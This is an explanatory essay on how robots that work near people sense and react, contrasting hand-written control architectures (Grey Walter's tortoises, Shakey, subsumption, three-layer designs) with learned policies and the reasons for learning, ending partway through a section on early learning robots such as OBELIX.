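# Programmed reaction and learning in robots that work near people

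## What does it mean for a robot to sense and react?

A robot is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings and moves in response, without a person steering every motion. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse carts, factory arms with cameras and two-legged humanoids. Engineers either write rules that connect the information to the motion, or use a computer program to fit that connection to data. This choice determines much of what the robot can do, and also how anyone can show that it is safe to stand beside. A person can read a written rule and work out its consequences, but nobody can yet do the same by reading the millions of fitted numbers in a trained network.

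A machine reacts when a signal from outside changes what it does next. A machine can move without reacting. Eighteenth-century automata, driven by stacks of cams and drums of pins, played flutes and wrote with quill pens, as Moravec (2003) recounts in the encyclopedia article *robotics*. A clockwork flute player performs the same tune whether or not someone puts a hand in front of it. The Unimate, an arm that went to work in a General Motors plant in 1961, repeated stored sequences of motions. In the twentieth century, electronics made it possible for machines to react.

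### The feedback loop

A *sensor* is a device that turns something in the world, such as distance, light or force, into a signal the robot's computer can read. An *actuator* is a motor or other part that moves the robot. The *controller* is the computer or circuit that takes in the sensor signals and sets the actuators. When the actuators move the robot, the sensors read something new, and the controller sets the actuators again. This cycle, which engineers call a feedback loop, repeats many times a second.

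Matarić (2007), in *The Robotics Primer*, an introductory textbook, explains the loop with a robot that follows a wall. The engineer picks a desired distance, say 60 to 90 cm. On each pass the controller compares the measured distance with the desired one, and the difference is the error. A crude rule turns the robot 45 degrees toward the wall when it is too far away and 45 degrees away when it is too near. The robot then zigzags and is hardly ever at the right distance. Measuring more often helps, and so does turning less sharply. Better still is a correction that grows and shrinks with the error:

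correction = K × error

The constant K is the gain. As a simplified example, suppose the robot is 20 cm too far out and each pass of the loop shifts it sideways by K times its error, leaving (1 − K) times the old error. With K = 0.5, the error runs 20, 10, 5, 2.5 cm. With K = 1.5, it runs 20, −10, 5, −2.5 cm, a zigzag that dies out. Above K = 2, each swing is larger than the last. If there is a delay and each correction uses a reading one pass old, the swings start to grow once K exceeds 1.

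Some loops have to run continuously. Matarić distinguishes goals that a robot reaches once, such as the end of a maze, from goals that it has to maintain, such as balance. A *dynamically stable robot*, such as a two-legged one, falls over if its balance control stops.

### What sensors get wrong

Some sensors measure the robot itself. Wheel encoders count turns of a shaft, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Their errors build up unnoticed. For example, an encoder still counts the turns of a wheel that is slipping on a wet floor. The sensors that matter most to a bystander measure the robot's surroundings, and each kind fails differently.

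The simplest touch sensor is a bump switch, which closes a circuit on contact. Its signal is clear, but it arrives after the collision and carries no information about what the robot hit.

Sonar detects surfaces at a distance by sending out a pulse of ultrasound and timing the echo. Sound travels about 34 cm per millisecond, so an echo that returns after 6 ms has travelled about 2 m, and the surface is about 1 m away. The common sensor that Matarić describes spreads its pulse over a 30-degree cone, which is about half a metre wide at that distance, and the reading does not show where in the cone the surface lies. A smooth wall at a shallow angle causes a worse error. The pulse glances off, bounces around the room and returns late or not at all, so the controller receives a long distance reading even though the wall is close.

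Sound is also slow. The lecture slides *Robot sensors* allow 200 ms for a reading at 30 m. A robot with a ring of twelve sonars cannot fire them all at once, because the echoes would mix. If each sonar waits for an echo from its full range of about 10 m, firing all twelve in turn takes about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers nearly a metre.

Laser scanners are far more precise. The model Matarić describes, now old, measured distances of up to 8 m to within 5 mm and took 361 readings across a half circle ten times a second. But it scanned only one flat plane, so if mounted at shin height it would detect a table's legs but not the tabletop.

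Cameras give a robot the most information of any sensor, but their output also takes the most processing. A small image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 262,144 brightness values, none of which directly measures distance or shows whether a person is present. Each value depends on the surface, the lamps in the room and the light reflected from other objects. A program that finds edges by looking for sharp changes in brightness also finds shadows. Two cameras a known distance apart make it possible to compute depth, but the extra processing adds delay.

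All of these signals carry *noise*, meaning random variation in the reading when nothing in the world has changed. Engineers average readings, combine different sensors, or have the robot turn and measure again from another angle. For sonar, Matarić suggests accepting short readings and checking long ones further. This makes sense near people because a false short reading causes a needless stop, while a false long one can cause a collision.

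### One reaction in numbers

A *programmed reaction* is a rule written by an engineer that fixes what the robot does for given sensor readings. Take a robot with a wheel on each side and a distance sensor facing forward and outward on each side. Its whole program is two lines, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second:

left wheel speed = 0.3 × (clear distance on the right, capped at 1)

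right wheel speed = 0.3 × (clear distance on the left, capped at 1)

When nothing is within a metre, both wheels run at 0.3 m/s and the robot drives straight. When a box is 0.5 m away on the left, the right wheel slows to 0.15 m/s while the left stays at 0.3, so the robot turns right, away from the box. If the wheels are 30 cm apart, it turns at about 29 degrees a second. As it turns, the clear distance on the left grows, the right wheel speeds up, and the path straightens out.

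The two lines contain two distances and two speeds. They include no representation of an obstacle, no list of objects, no map, and no step at which the controller decides that something is in the way. A box, a wall, a child's leg and a stray echo all produce the same wheel speeds if they produce the same reading. Matarić distinguishes between asking what the robot should do in response to a sensor reading and asking what the world was like when the sensor took it. This program uses the reading only to determine what the robot should do.

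The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described this sort of wiring in a 1984 book of thought experiments about imaginary vehicles. The teaching text *Braitenberg Vehicles* calls one of these vehicles 3b. In vehicle 3b, a stronger signal from the left light sensor slows the right motor, so the vehicle veers away from the lamp.

A program this short is easy to check. No sensor reading, accurate or not, can drive a wheel faster than 0.3 m/s. If the two sensors report whole centimetres from 0 to 100, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs of readings, and a laptop can list the wheel speeds for all of them in an instant. Such a list is impossible for a controller that takes in the small camera image, because with 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 630,000 digits.

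The check also turns up faults. If a flat wall stands squarely ahead and both sensors read 0.5 m, both wheels drop to 0.15 m/s and the robot keeps moving straight toward the wall, slowing as it goes, until noise in one sensor makes it turn. If the left sonar pulse glances off a smooth surface, the missing echo counts as clear space, and the rule, correctly applied to this false reading, runs the right wheel at full speed. Moravec objects that robots built from direct links between sensors and motors behave erratically when their sensors are momentarily misled, which he thought ruled the approach out for larger, more dangerous machines. The objection is sound for a robot that acts on every reading, but it is weaker if the engineer adds a second kind of sensor or arranges many such rules in layers, with some able to override others.

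### Grey Walter's tortoises

Real machines ran on a few links of this kind about 1948. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, and his wife Vivian built two small three-wheeled robots at home, which he called tortoises. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reconstructed their history from archives. Walter's son remembered no talk of robots in the spring of 1948, but by December 1949 Walter was showing the pair, Elmer and Elsie, to the press, and one newspaper reported that Elmer was more than a year old.

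Each tortoise had a light sensor that turned with the front wheel, a shell that closed a switch when it touched something, two vacuum tubes, one motor for driving and one for steering. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, set out what each condition did to the motors:

| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Looping path over the floor |
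| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Run toward the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Swerve away |
| Shell touching something | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | Push, turn, push again |

These four conditions produced movement that visitors readily took for an animal's. A tortoise approached a lamp, veered off when it got too close and circled at a distance. It did not get stuck between two equal lamps, because the rotating sensor always met one of them first. On its way to a light it pushed small objects aside, and Walter noted that it sometimes seemed to have arranged them neatly against the wall, though no part of its circuit was for tidying.

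Some of the well-known accounts of these robots rest on weak evidence. Walter also described a robot dancing in front of a mirror, with its headlamp switching off whenever the sensor caught its reflection and on again when the reflection vanished. Holland points out that in the surviving photograph the robot carries a candle to trace its path, and the candle is much brighter than the headlamp. In a BBC newsreel of the period, one tortoise fails to respond to an obstacle, and someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight line for the final run home. The evidence that the robots approached light is much stronger, since the candle trails in other photographs show it.

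The tidying is the problem for anyone sharing a room with such a machine. An engineer can read from the circuit how fast the motors will run at every light level, but the row of objects against the wall resulted from the circuit and the room together. Knowing the rule is therefore not enough to predict everything the robot will do in a furnished room.

### Policies and degrees of learning

Walter soon added a circuit that learned, so that he could train a tortoise with a whistle. A robot's *policy* is the whole mapping from what it senses to what it does, whether programmed or learned. The wheeled robot's two lines and the tortoise's table are both policies.

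A *learned policy* is one whose settings come from data or trial and error instead of being chosen by an engineer. For example, the wheeled robot could set the speed of each wheel to a × (left distance) + b × (right distance) + c, with separate values of a, b and c for each wheel. A program would adjust these six numbers until the robot drives as a person did in a set of recordings. A *vision-language-action model* is a much larger learned policy. It is a neural network, often with billions of settings, that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements.

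*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. A policy with six parameters fitted in a corridor with rough walls may work poorly in a lobby full of glass.

A *frozen policy* is a learned policy that no longer changes once the robot is in use. *Learning in service* means that a robot changes its own policy while it is in use. A vacuum cleaner that stores a map of a new flat has new information but the same policy, as long as its way of using maps stays fixed. If a manufacturer retrains a policy in its laboratory and sends out an update, it replaces one frozen policy with another, so the robot has not learned in service. However, what the manufacturer showed about the old policy may not hold for the new one.

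How far a robot learns can then be measured in four degrees:

1. No learning. Engineers write every step from sensor reading to motor command, as in the wheeled robot and the first tortoises.
2. Learned perception with programmed reaction. A trained network turns a camera image into a statement such as "person, 1.8 m, left", and a written rule slows the robot when that distance falls below 2 m.
3. A learned policy frozen before use. Training sets the path from sensing to movement, and the settings then stay as they are.
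4. A policy that goes on learning in service. The settings a tester examined in March may not be the settings at work in June.

Whether a robot's protection of people may be learned is a separate question from whether the rest of its behavior is learned. A *safety function* is a part of the control system that reduces a risk to people, such as by stopping the robot when someone comes close. A *safety filter* checks each action a policy proposes and changes or blocks any that would break a safety condition. An arm can run on a frozen learned policy while a programmed circuit uses a laser scanner to stop it whenever someone steps inside a marked zone. A cart can follow a fully programmed route but depend on a trained network to detect the people it must stop for. A mistake in what the cart learned is more likely to hurt someone than a mistake in what the arm learned, even though the cart has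 learned less.

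## How are programmed reactions organised, and what do they do well?

A two-line program can steer a robot around a box, but sending the robot to a particular room takes many rules. Engineers then have to decide which rule controls the motors at each moment, what the robot should remember and how far ahead it should plan. They call the program's overall structure its architecture. Robot builders tried three main kinds between the 1960s and the 1990s. In *sense-plan-act*, the robot builds a model of its surroundings, uses the model to make a plan and then carries out the plan. In *subsumption*, simple reactions run in layers, with very little modelling or planning. A *three-layer architecture* runs fast reactions alongside a slow planner, and a program between them selects which reactions to switch on.

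### Sense, plan, act

The Stanford Research Institute in California built the best-known sense-plan-act robot, Shakey, and worked on it from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and wire touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) contains the project's collected technical reports. The team simplified the robot's rooms by painting large boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white, choosing floor tiles with no visible markings and running a dark moulding along the foot of the walls.

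Shakey's model of these rooms was a list of 170 statements in formal logic, for example that a certain door joins two rooms or that the robot can push a certain box. For each action, the engineers wrote down what must be true beforehand, which statements the action makes false and which it makes true. To go through a door, the robot must be next to it and the door must be unblocked. Going through replaces the statement that the robot is in the old room with one that it is in the new room.

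A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a chain of actions that would make the goal true. In one task, someone typed an English command to block a doorway with box 2. Five actions solve it: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

STRIPS planned from the list of statements, so its plan could only be as current as that list. If planning takes T seconds and a person walks at speed v, that person can be v × T away from the modelled position by the time the robot moves. At 1.4 m/s, this distance is 14 cm if planning takes 0.1 seconds and 14 m if it takes 10 seconds.

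Some early robots were far slower than that. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes a camera-guided cart that stopped, took pictures, computed a path, rolled about a metre and stopped again. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, long enough for a pedestrian to walk at least 840 m. A 20-metre indoor course took about five hours, the longest the video system's battery could last. Outdoors, the cart got around two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec gives harsh lighting and moving shadows as major reasons for the poorer result. The shadows shifted while the cart crept along, so the scene changed too fast for the planner even with nobody in it.

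In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a 1998 book chapter, Gat describes a second problem with a one-way chain from sensing to acting. If one step of a plan has an unexpected outcome, the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", because someone has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

This second criticism is not quite fair to Shakey. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written in part by two of the robot's builders, describes a program called PLANEX that monitored each plan as the robot carried it out. After every action, PLANEX looked for steps whose conditions all held and chose the one nearest the goal, so it could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary by chance. If no step's conditions held, STRIPS made a new plan.

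The individual actions had similar checks built in. For going through a doorway, the computer scanned this table from the top, carried out the action beside the first true condition, and then scanned again:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| In front of the door, and the door is open | Drive through |
| Near the door, and the door is open | Line up with the door |
| Near the door, not known whether it is open | Take a picture of the door |
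| The door is closed | Give up and report failure |
| Anything else | Drive to a point near the door |

Shakey was still poorly prepared for people. As Nilsson explains, PLANEX checked its conditions against the model, which included the assumption that new objects could appear in only one of the seven rooms. The program used that assumption to decide when to take pictures, so a visitor who walked into any other room could be missing from the model. Brooks later pointed out in *Intelligence without Reason* that Shakey, Moravec's cart and a French robot called Hilare operated in mostly static environments. Monitoring the plan reduced the harm from failed steps, but it did not make the robot fast enough to share a corridor with people.

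### Subsumption

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided the work of controlling a robot by what the robot should be able to do. Other builders had one program each for sensing, modelling, planning and moving, and the robot could do nothing until all of them worked. Brooks listed eight levels of competence. Level 0 is to avoid contact with objects, level 1 is to wander without hitting anything, and level 2 is to explore by heading for places that look reachable. The higher levels include making maps and reasoning about how objects behave. Brooks had finished levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

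The builders start with a complete controller for level 0, debug it thoroughly and never alter it. They then add a layer for level 1 on top, and so on. Each layer consists of modules, and each module is a *finite state machine*, a small program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. No module that Brooks had written needed more than sixteen states. The modules have no shared memory or central controller, and communicate only by sending messages along fixed connections.

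A higher layer takes over from a lower one by *suppression*. It sends messages to the input of a module in the lower layer, and for a set time after each message, the module receives the higher layer's messages instead of its usual ones. The lower layer keeps computing and sending as before, but its messages to that input are lost. If the higher layer stops sending, the set time runs out and the lower layer's messages get through again.

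Suppose such a robot stands in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide with only the avoid layer running. The program treats each sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, with strength 1/d² for an object d metres away, and adds up the pushes. The two walls are each 1 m away, so their pushes cancel and the robot stays where it is. When a person walks toward it, the push from the person rises from 0.25 at 2 m to 4 at 0.5 m. Once the total push is large enough, a module sends a command to turn and roll away. A separate module sends a halt signal if anything is directly ahead.

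The wander layer picks a new heading every ten seconds or so and adds a pull in that direction to the pushes from obstacles. Suppose the pull has strength 3 and points along the corridor, and a box stands 1 m away, 45 degrees to the left. The box pushes with strength 1, which is 0.71 backward and 0.71 to the right. The total is 2.29 forward and 0.71 to the right, so the robot steers about 17 degrees to the right of its heading. If the box is 0.7 m away at the same angle, the push is twice as strong and the robot steers about 43 degrees to the right. This command suppresses the avoid layer's command, which would have sent the robot straight away from the box, but the halt signal still works.

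The explore layer starts after the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It stops the wandering, looks for a long stretch of open floor and sends headings toward the far end instead of random ones. If a person steps in the way, the wander layer's sum bends the path around them. Another module tracks the robot's actual movement, so the explore layer can correct the heading and still reach the far end.

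*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), an earlier memo with the same title, demonstrated the system only in simulation. By 1986 the system was running on a real robot about 43 cm across, with twelve sonars and two cameras. The robot spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room. A separate computer, linked by radio, did most of the computing.

With only the avoid layer, the robot found a large open space and stayed there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. With the explore layer, it went around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal, sometimes by squeezing between obstacles. The program meant to find open floor from camera images was not ready, so the robot used sonar instead.

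Brooks reports that the robot hit nothing in several hours of running on its own, but adds that the people moving around it had been careful to move slowly. A few hours among cooperative colleagues is weak evidence that a robot is safe, but much better evidence that a robot can respond to moving people without a detailed model of the room.

### Three layers side by side

Gat acknowledges that subsumption was a dramatic early success at moving around without collisions, but argues that it advanced no further. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, was programmed to find and fetch soda cans in an office. According to Gat, there is no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a fault, and no later subsumption robot matched Herbert's abilities.

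Gat suggests that the architecture has no good way to manage complexity. A higher layer acts on the internal connections of a lower one, so engineers cannot design the two separately. Gat quotes Hartley, an engineer who found that even a small change to a low layer or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one.

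Another criticism is that subsumption robots remember too little. They store as little information as possible because it can go out of date. But a wall that vanishes from the sonar readings is probably still there, and a robot that remembered the wall would not drive into it.

Gat had a stake in this argument, having designed a competing architecture called ATLANTIS. Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a small robot with about 4,000 bytes of memory in total, whose layers gave each other input and advice instead of overriding each other. Tooth collected foam cups and carried them to a light bulb over dozens of trials without failing, but Gat concedes that Herbert's task was much harder. The point about memory does not depend on this comparison, since any robot with sonar can stop detecting a smooth wall.

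Three research groups arrived at the same compromise around 1991. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, describe a version called 3T. All three layers run at once, so the fast reactions never wait for the planner. Gat sorts the work by what each layer needs to remember, while Bonasso and colleagues sort it partly by speed:

| Layer | Job | Memory | Time per cycle in 3T | How far a person walks meanwhile |
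|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs feedback loops, such as following a wall | Almost none | Milliseconds | 1.4 cm in 10 ms |
| Sequencer | Chooses which loops run and responds to failures | What has happened so far | Tenths of a second | 14 cm in 0.1 s |
| Planner | Works out routes and the order of tasks | Predictions about the future | Seconds to tens of seconds | 14 m in 10 s |

Gat also wants every loop in the controller to detect its own failures. No wall-following rule always works on a real robot, but if the rule signals when it has lost the wall, the sequencer can try something else.

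Bonasso and colleagues tested this division of labour on a simulated space station robot. When one of its arms failed, the sequencer gave the job to another arm, and the planner changed the assignments for later tasks. After enough failures, the planner dropped the plan and sent the robot back to its dock. The planner was not always necessary. A robot called Chip used only the two lower layers to collect trash from the floor. It picked up hundreds of pieces over many trials and ran for several hours without difficulty.

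Robots with hand-written control of this kind are still in use. Kuipers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the Mars rover Curiosity planned paths around obstacles with Field D*, a descendant of a route-finding method invented for Shakey. They also named the PR2, a two-armed research robot, and the SaviOne, a delivery robot, which both used nested state machines. In these, an engineer specifies each action and the conditions for moving on to the next. These examples show that the approach outlasted the laboratories where it began, but they don't show how much of the control in new robots is still written by hand.

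### Reading the program before the robot runs

Defenders of programmed reaction claim that it is fast, that an engineer can read the robot's behaviour from the code and trace any fault to its cause, and that test results stay valid until someone edits the program. Alfred, a cylindrical robot 30 cm across that Gat describes in detail, is a good test of these claims. In a 1993 contest, it was the only robot to finish an event that involved finding its way through a maze. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

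Alfred had a safety routine that was always running. It divided the space in front of the robot into five regions, two close by and three farther out, and applied the first of these rules whose condition held:

1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while backing up, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle in a close region, stop.
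4. If there is an obstacle in a farther region, slow down.
5. Otherwise, speed up gradually to a maximum.

Each of the five regions is either clear or occupied, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With three collision conditions (none, forward, backward), there are 96 cases, which an engineer can check by hand in an afternoon. The rules also slow the robot as soon as one reading shows an obstacle, but speed it up again only after a series of clear readings, so a few missed echoes do little harm.

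An engineer can also find a hazard by reading the rules, without switching the robot on. Rule 1 comes before rule 3, and the routine did not use the sonars that faced backward. After a bump in front, the robot therefore rolls backward without checking for anyone behind it, and rule 2 stops it only after it has hit them. Gat made the robot back up because the program detected collisions from a rise in motor current, by which time the drive was already under strain, and simply stopping would have kept it under strain. The hazard hardly matters in a small contest robot, but in a heavy machine it could injure someone.

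Alfred's wall-following rule shows how engineers trace a fault. The obvious rule is to correct the robot's course in proportion to the error in its distance from the wall. But if the robot turns too sharply toward a smooth wall, the sonar pulse glances off and the measured distance is too long. The rule then turns the robot further toward the wall, which makes the next reading worse, and this repeats until the robot hits the wall or the safety routine stops it.

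Every step from reading to motor command was visible, so the cause could be found and corrected. Alfred's program ignored any reading much longer than the last known distance, turned the robot back toward its last good heading, and stopped it after 2 m without a valid reading.

Programmed reactions run quickly, but the robot does not always react quickly. Alfred and Brooks's robot each had a ring of twelve sonars. If the sonars in such a ring fire one at a time, some readings are old by the time the controller uses them, however short the code is.

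A programmed robot's code stays the same until someone edits it, but its test results also depend on its sensors, its wheels and the room. Any of these can change, so an earlier result may no longer hold.

Adding a layer causes a similar problem. Brooks could leave his avoid layer unaltered, and the tests of that layer on its own remained correct. But once the wander layer was suppressing some of the avoid layer's commands, the robot was running a different policy, which needed its own tests. Brooks's modules also ran without a common clock, and he notes that messages were lost quite often, so two runs with the same sensor readings could produce different movements if the messages arrived at different times.

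The rules in Brooks's own robot combined to produce a back-and-forth motion that no rule in the program called for. When the wander layer was running, the robot tended to overshoot its path slightly and end up so close to obstacles that the avoid layer pushed it back.

With the explore layer, sonar errors sometimes produced a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove toward it until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly balanced. A threshold meant to prevent trivial movements then blocked further commands, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, the module designed to start exploration whenever the robot was idle chose another goal, which also got the robot unstuck.

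Brooks could explain all of this afterwards, which is an advantage over a controller whose workings nobody can follow. Predicting it is much harder, as it was with the tidying by Walter's tortoises.

An engineer can therefore be much more certain about limits on a robot's commands than about the path it will take. The 96 cases show that Alfred gets no command to drive forward while its program registers an obstacle in a close region, but not where Alfred will be in a minute or whether its sonar will register a person standing close by. For someone beside the robot, a reliable limit on its movement is often more useful than a forecast of its route, and engineers can use the same kind of short, checkable rule to limit a learned policy's commands. However, someone has to write a rule for every kind of situation the robot will meet, and Alfred's creators had to cover only some furniture, some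 boxes and a maze.

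## Why want a robot to learn at all?

People usually argue that robots should learn because no programmer can write enough rules. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and people cannot state many of their own skills as rules. Robots also wear and rooms change after the programming is finished. Some also hold that a robot can understand a concept such as "injury" only through experience. Some of these premises are much stronger than others, and they support different amounts of learning.

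### More situations than anyone can list

An on-off sensor has two possible readings, so n such sensors have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten sensors have 1,024 combinations, and an engineer who spent a minute on each would finish in about 17 hours. Thirty sensors have 1,073,741,824, which would take 34 years at one per second, working nonstop. A 10-by-10-pixel picture, with each pixel black or white, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions, and a real camera image has vastly more.

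This kind of count was central to a dispute in the late 1980s. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planning program should work out a reaction for every situation it anticipates, instead of one chain of steps from a known start to a goal. If someone moves a block while the robot is stacking, the robot finds the new situation in its *universal plan* and continues from there. Schoppers wrote that, until then, engineers had produced reactive behaviour only by programming it by hand.

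Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be too big to store. He imagined building one as a circuit of gates, each with two on-off inputs and one output, and counted. Take the simplest case, in which the plan only decides whether to act. Each of the 2ⁿ situations can get a yes or a no, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. The number of circuits with g gates is at most

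16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

because there are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2g + 1 connections can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. Small circuits are therefore far too few to represent all the plans. Setting the two numbers equal gives about 60 gates for 10 sensors and about 20 million for 30.

Ginsberg argued that robots should plan while they run, not that they should learn. In his example, someone is trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a while, the person may carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. Ginsberg also accepted that designers can plan ahead for every reasonably likely situation.

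Chapman (1989) pointed out in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the count applies only to arbitrary plans, in which two nearly identical situations may call for unrelated actions. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that rules can exploit. If thirty sensors each detect whether something is close, the rule "stop if any sensor is on" covers all but one of the 1,073,741,824 possible situations.

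Chapman's program Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks in a simulated world. Forty-five blocks can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a circuit of 152 gates and a simulated visual system. It puts a marker on a block with the right letter, moves a second marker up to the top of the pile, and moves blocks from the top to the table until the marked block is clear. The letters on the blocks above it don't matter, so the program needs no rules about them.

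But Blockhead took the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. A robot with a camera would first have to find the blocks in an image, which is much of the difficulty. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, made a more modest defence, arguing that storing reactions for whole classes of situations uses memory but saves time when the robot has to respond.

Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later found that neither side had settled the matter formally. They proved that for some planning problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and able to reach the goal from every situation where the goal is reachable. Here "small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the proof assumes a widely held conjecture about computation. The result applies to any mechanism that maps situations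 to actions within those limits, including a frozen neural network, so training does not avoid the limitation.

The number of situations is therefore a poor reason to prefer learning. A better reason is that the designer may not know which differences between situations matter. The rule "Stop if any sensor is on" would keep a robot from ever moving in a crowded kitchen, and a more useful rule has to distinguish a hanging towel from a sleeve with an arm in it. Examples can supply distinctions the designer never thought of, but only if someone collected the right examples. If the training data include nobody crawling across the floor, the designer has failed to foresee crawling children, just as if they had left out a rule.

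Chapman conceded that hand-built circuits have limits. He listed the best criticisms of Pengi, an earlier program that he and Philip Agre had written to play a video game: it was specific to one domain, it did not improve with practice, and it could not detect certain kinds of novelty. He thought the ability to learn skills from practice might address all of them.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

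In the 1980s, Hans Moravec, who had built the slow camera-guided cart, observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or do well on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and move so well that they are hardly aware of doing it.

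A programmer who asks an expert for rules often gets none. Although a chess player can usually explain why a move is bad, someone who catches a slipping cup cannot say how far each finger moved, or what in the scene showed that the cup was slipping.

Learning helps when it is easier to specify what counts as success than to program the skill itself, and it is often much easier. Mahadevan and Connell (1991), in *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave this as a main attraction of training by reward.

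However, engineers do not have to copy how people do things. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a shin without identifying it as a shin, and wheels remove the need to walk. Even walking can be programmed. *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a hand-designed controller that let a six-legged robot cross rough ground and follow a person by infrared. The premise is strongest where engineers have no such alternative, as when a robot has to fold a shirt or recognise a person half hidden by a door.

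The evolutionary explanation also gives a reason to limit what a robot has to learn. Brooks noted that most animals have a great deal of skill built in. On this view, evolution supplies a structure within which the individual learns more specialised skills. If seeing and moving took evolution that long, it would be odd to expect a robot to learn them quickly from nothing.

### Wear and change

Suppose the small robot with wheels 30 cm apart drives at 0.3 m/s, and its left tyre has worn down by 2%. The left wheel now covers 0.294 m each second, and the robot curves left by a little over one degree a second. After 3 m it is about 30 cm off its intended path.

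A robot can handle small changes like this without learning. A feedback loop corrects for drift whatever the cause. In the wall-following loop with a gain of 0.5, a drift of 1 cm per pass leaves the robot a steady 2 cm from the desired distance, because the loop corrects half the error on each pass and half of 2 cm cancels the drift. A technician could also measure the tyre and change one number in the program.

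Learning is more useful when the change is large or of an unexpected kind. If a leg motor fails, the old rules for coordinating the legs may be useless, and a technician cannot repair them by adjusting one number. A warehouse may start stocking soft bags instead of boxes. A policy therefore sometimes has to change after the robot enters service, but the robot may not have to make the change itself. A manufacturer can often retrain the policy in a laboratory and test the new version before any robot uses it.

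### Learning what an injury is

Some people argue that a robot cannot follow a rule such as "do not injure anyone" until it has learned what an injury is, and that it can learn this only by acting and registering what happens. A rule in a program needs a condition that the sensors can test, and no sensor measures injury. A definition only replaces the word with others, such as "harm" or "damage", which need tests of their own. Philosophers call this difficulty of connecting words to the world the symbol grounding problem.

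Someone has to relate harm to what a robot can measure, but an engineer can often do that. A cart that stops when its scanner detects anything within a metre needs no concept of injury. The case for learning is stronger for harms that limits on speed or distance would not prevent, because nobody can list them all. A household robot could hand a hot pan to a toddler, or leave a bucket at the top of the stairs, while moving slowly and touching nobody.

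Even so, direct experience is a bad way to learn about them, because each error in the robot's trial and error would injure someone. The robot would also miss much of the outcome, since a bruise may appear hours later and in another room. Developers could use recorded accidents, simulations or labelled examples instead, but the robot would then be learning from material that people had selected, and the claim that it must learn from its own experience would no longer hold. Of all the premises, this one gives the least support to letting a robot learn while it works among people.

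### Early robots that learned

In the early 1950s, Grey Walter built a learning circuit called CORA, for "conditioned reflex analogue", that imitated Pavlov's experiments with dogs. His robot tortoises already reacted to light and touch. Walter would blow a whistle at about the moment one of these signals arrived, and the circuit stored a trace of the coincidence. After enough pairings, the whistle alone triggered the tortoise's existing reaction to that signal. The tortoise learned no new movements, and the effect faded without further pairings.

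Maes and Brooks (1990), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, had a six-legged robot learn when to use movements it already had. Each movement, or behaviour, had its own program, which looked for the conditions under which the movement was most likely to bring positive feedback and least likely to bring negative feedback. As a simplified example, suppose that lifting the left front leg leads to a fall in eight trials out of ten when the left middle leg is in the air, but in only one out of ten when the middle leg is on the ground. The program would then learn to lift the front leg only when the middle leg is down. The robot learned to walk forward, which Brooks had already achieved with a hand-designed controller for a six-legged machine.

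The method did not carry over easily to other bodies. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried it on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell over. A six-legged robot can lift three feet at once and still stand on the other three, but a four-legged robot that lifts even one foot has to keep its weight over the triangle formed by the remaining three. Taylor also built a physical robot but ran out of time to test the method on it.

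Mahadevan and Connell compared learned behaviour with hand-written code. Their robot, OBELIX, was a round machine about 30 cm across that had to find cardboard boxes, push them across a room and free itself when it got stuck. Each of its eight sonars gave one bit for near objects and one for farther objects. With one more bit for contact and one for a stalled motor, the robot had 18 bits of input, or 262,144 possible states. In each state it could go forward or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

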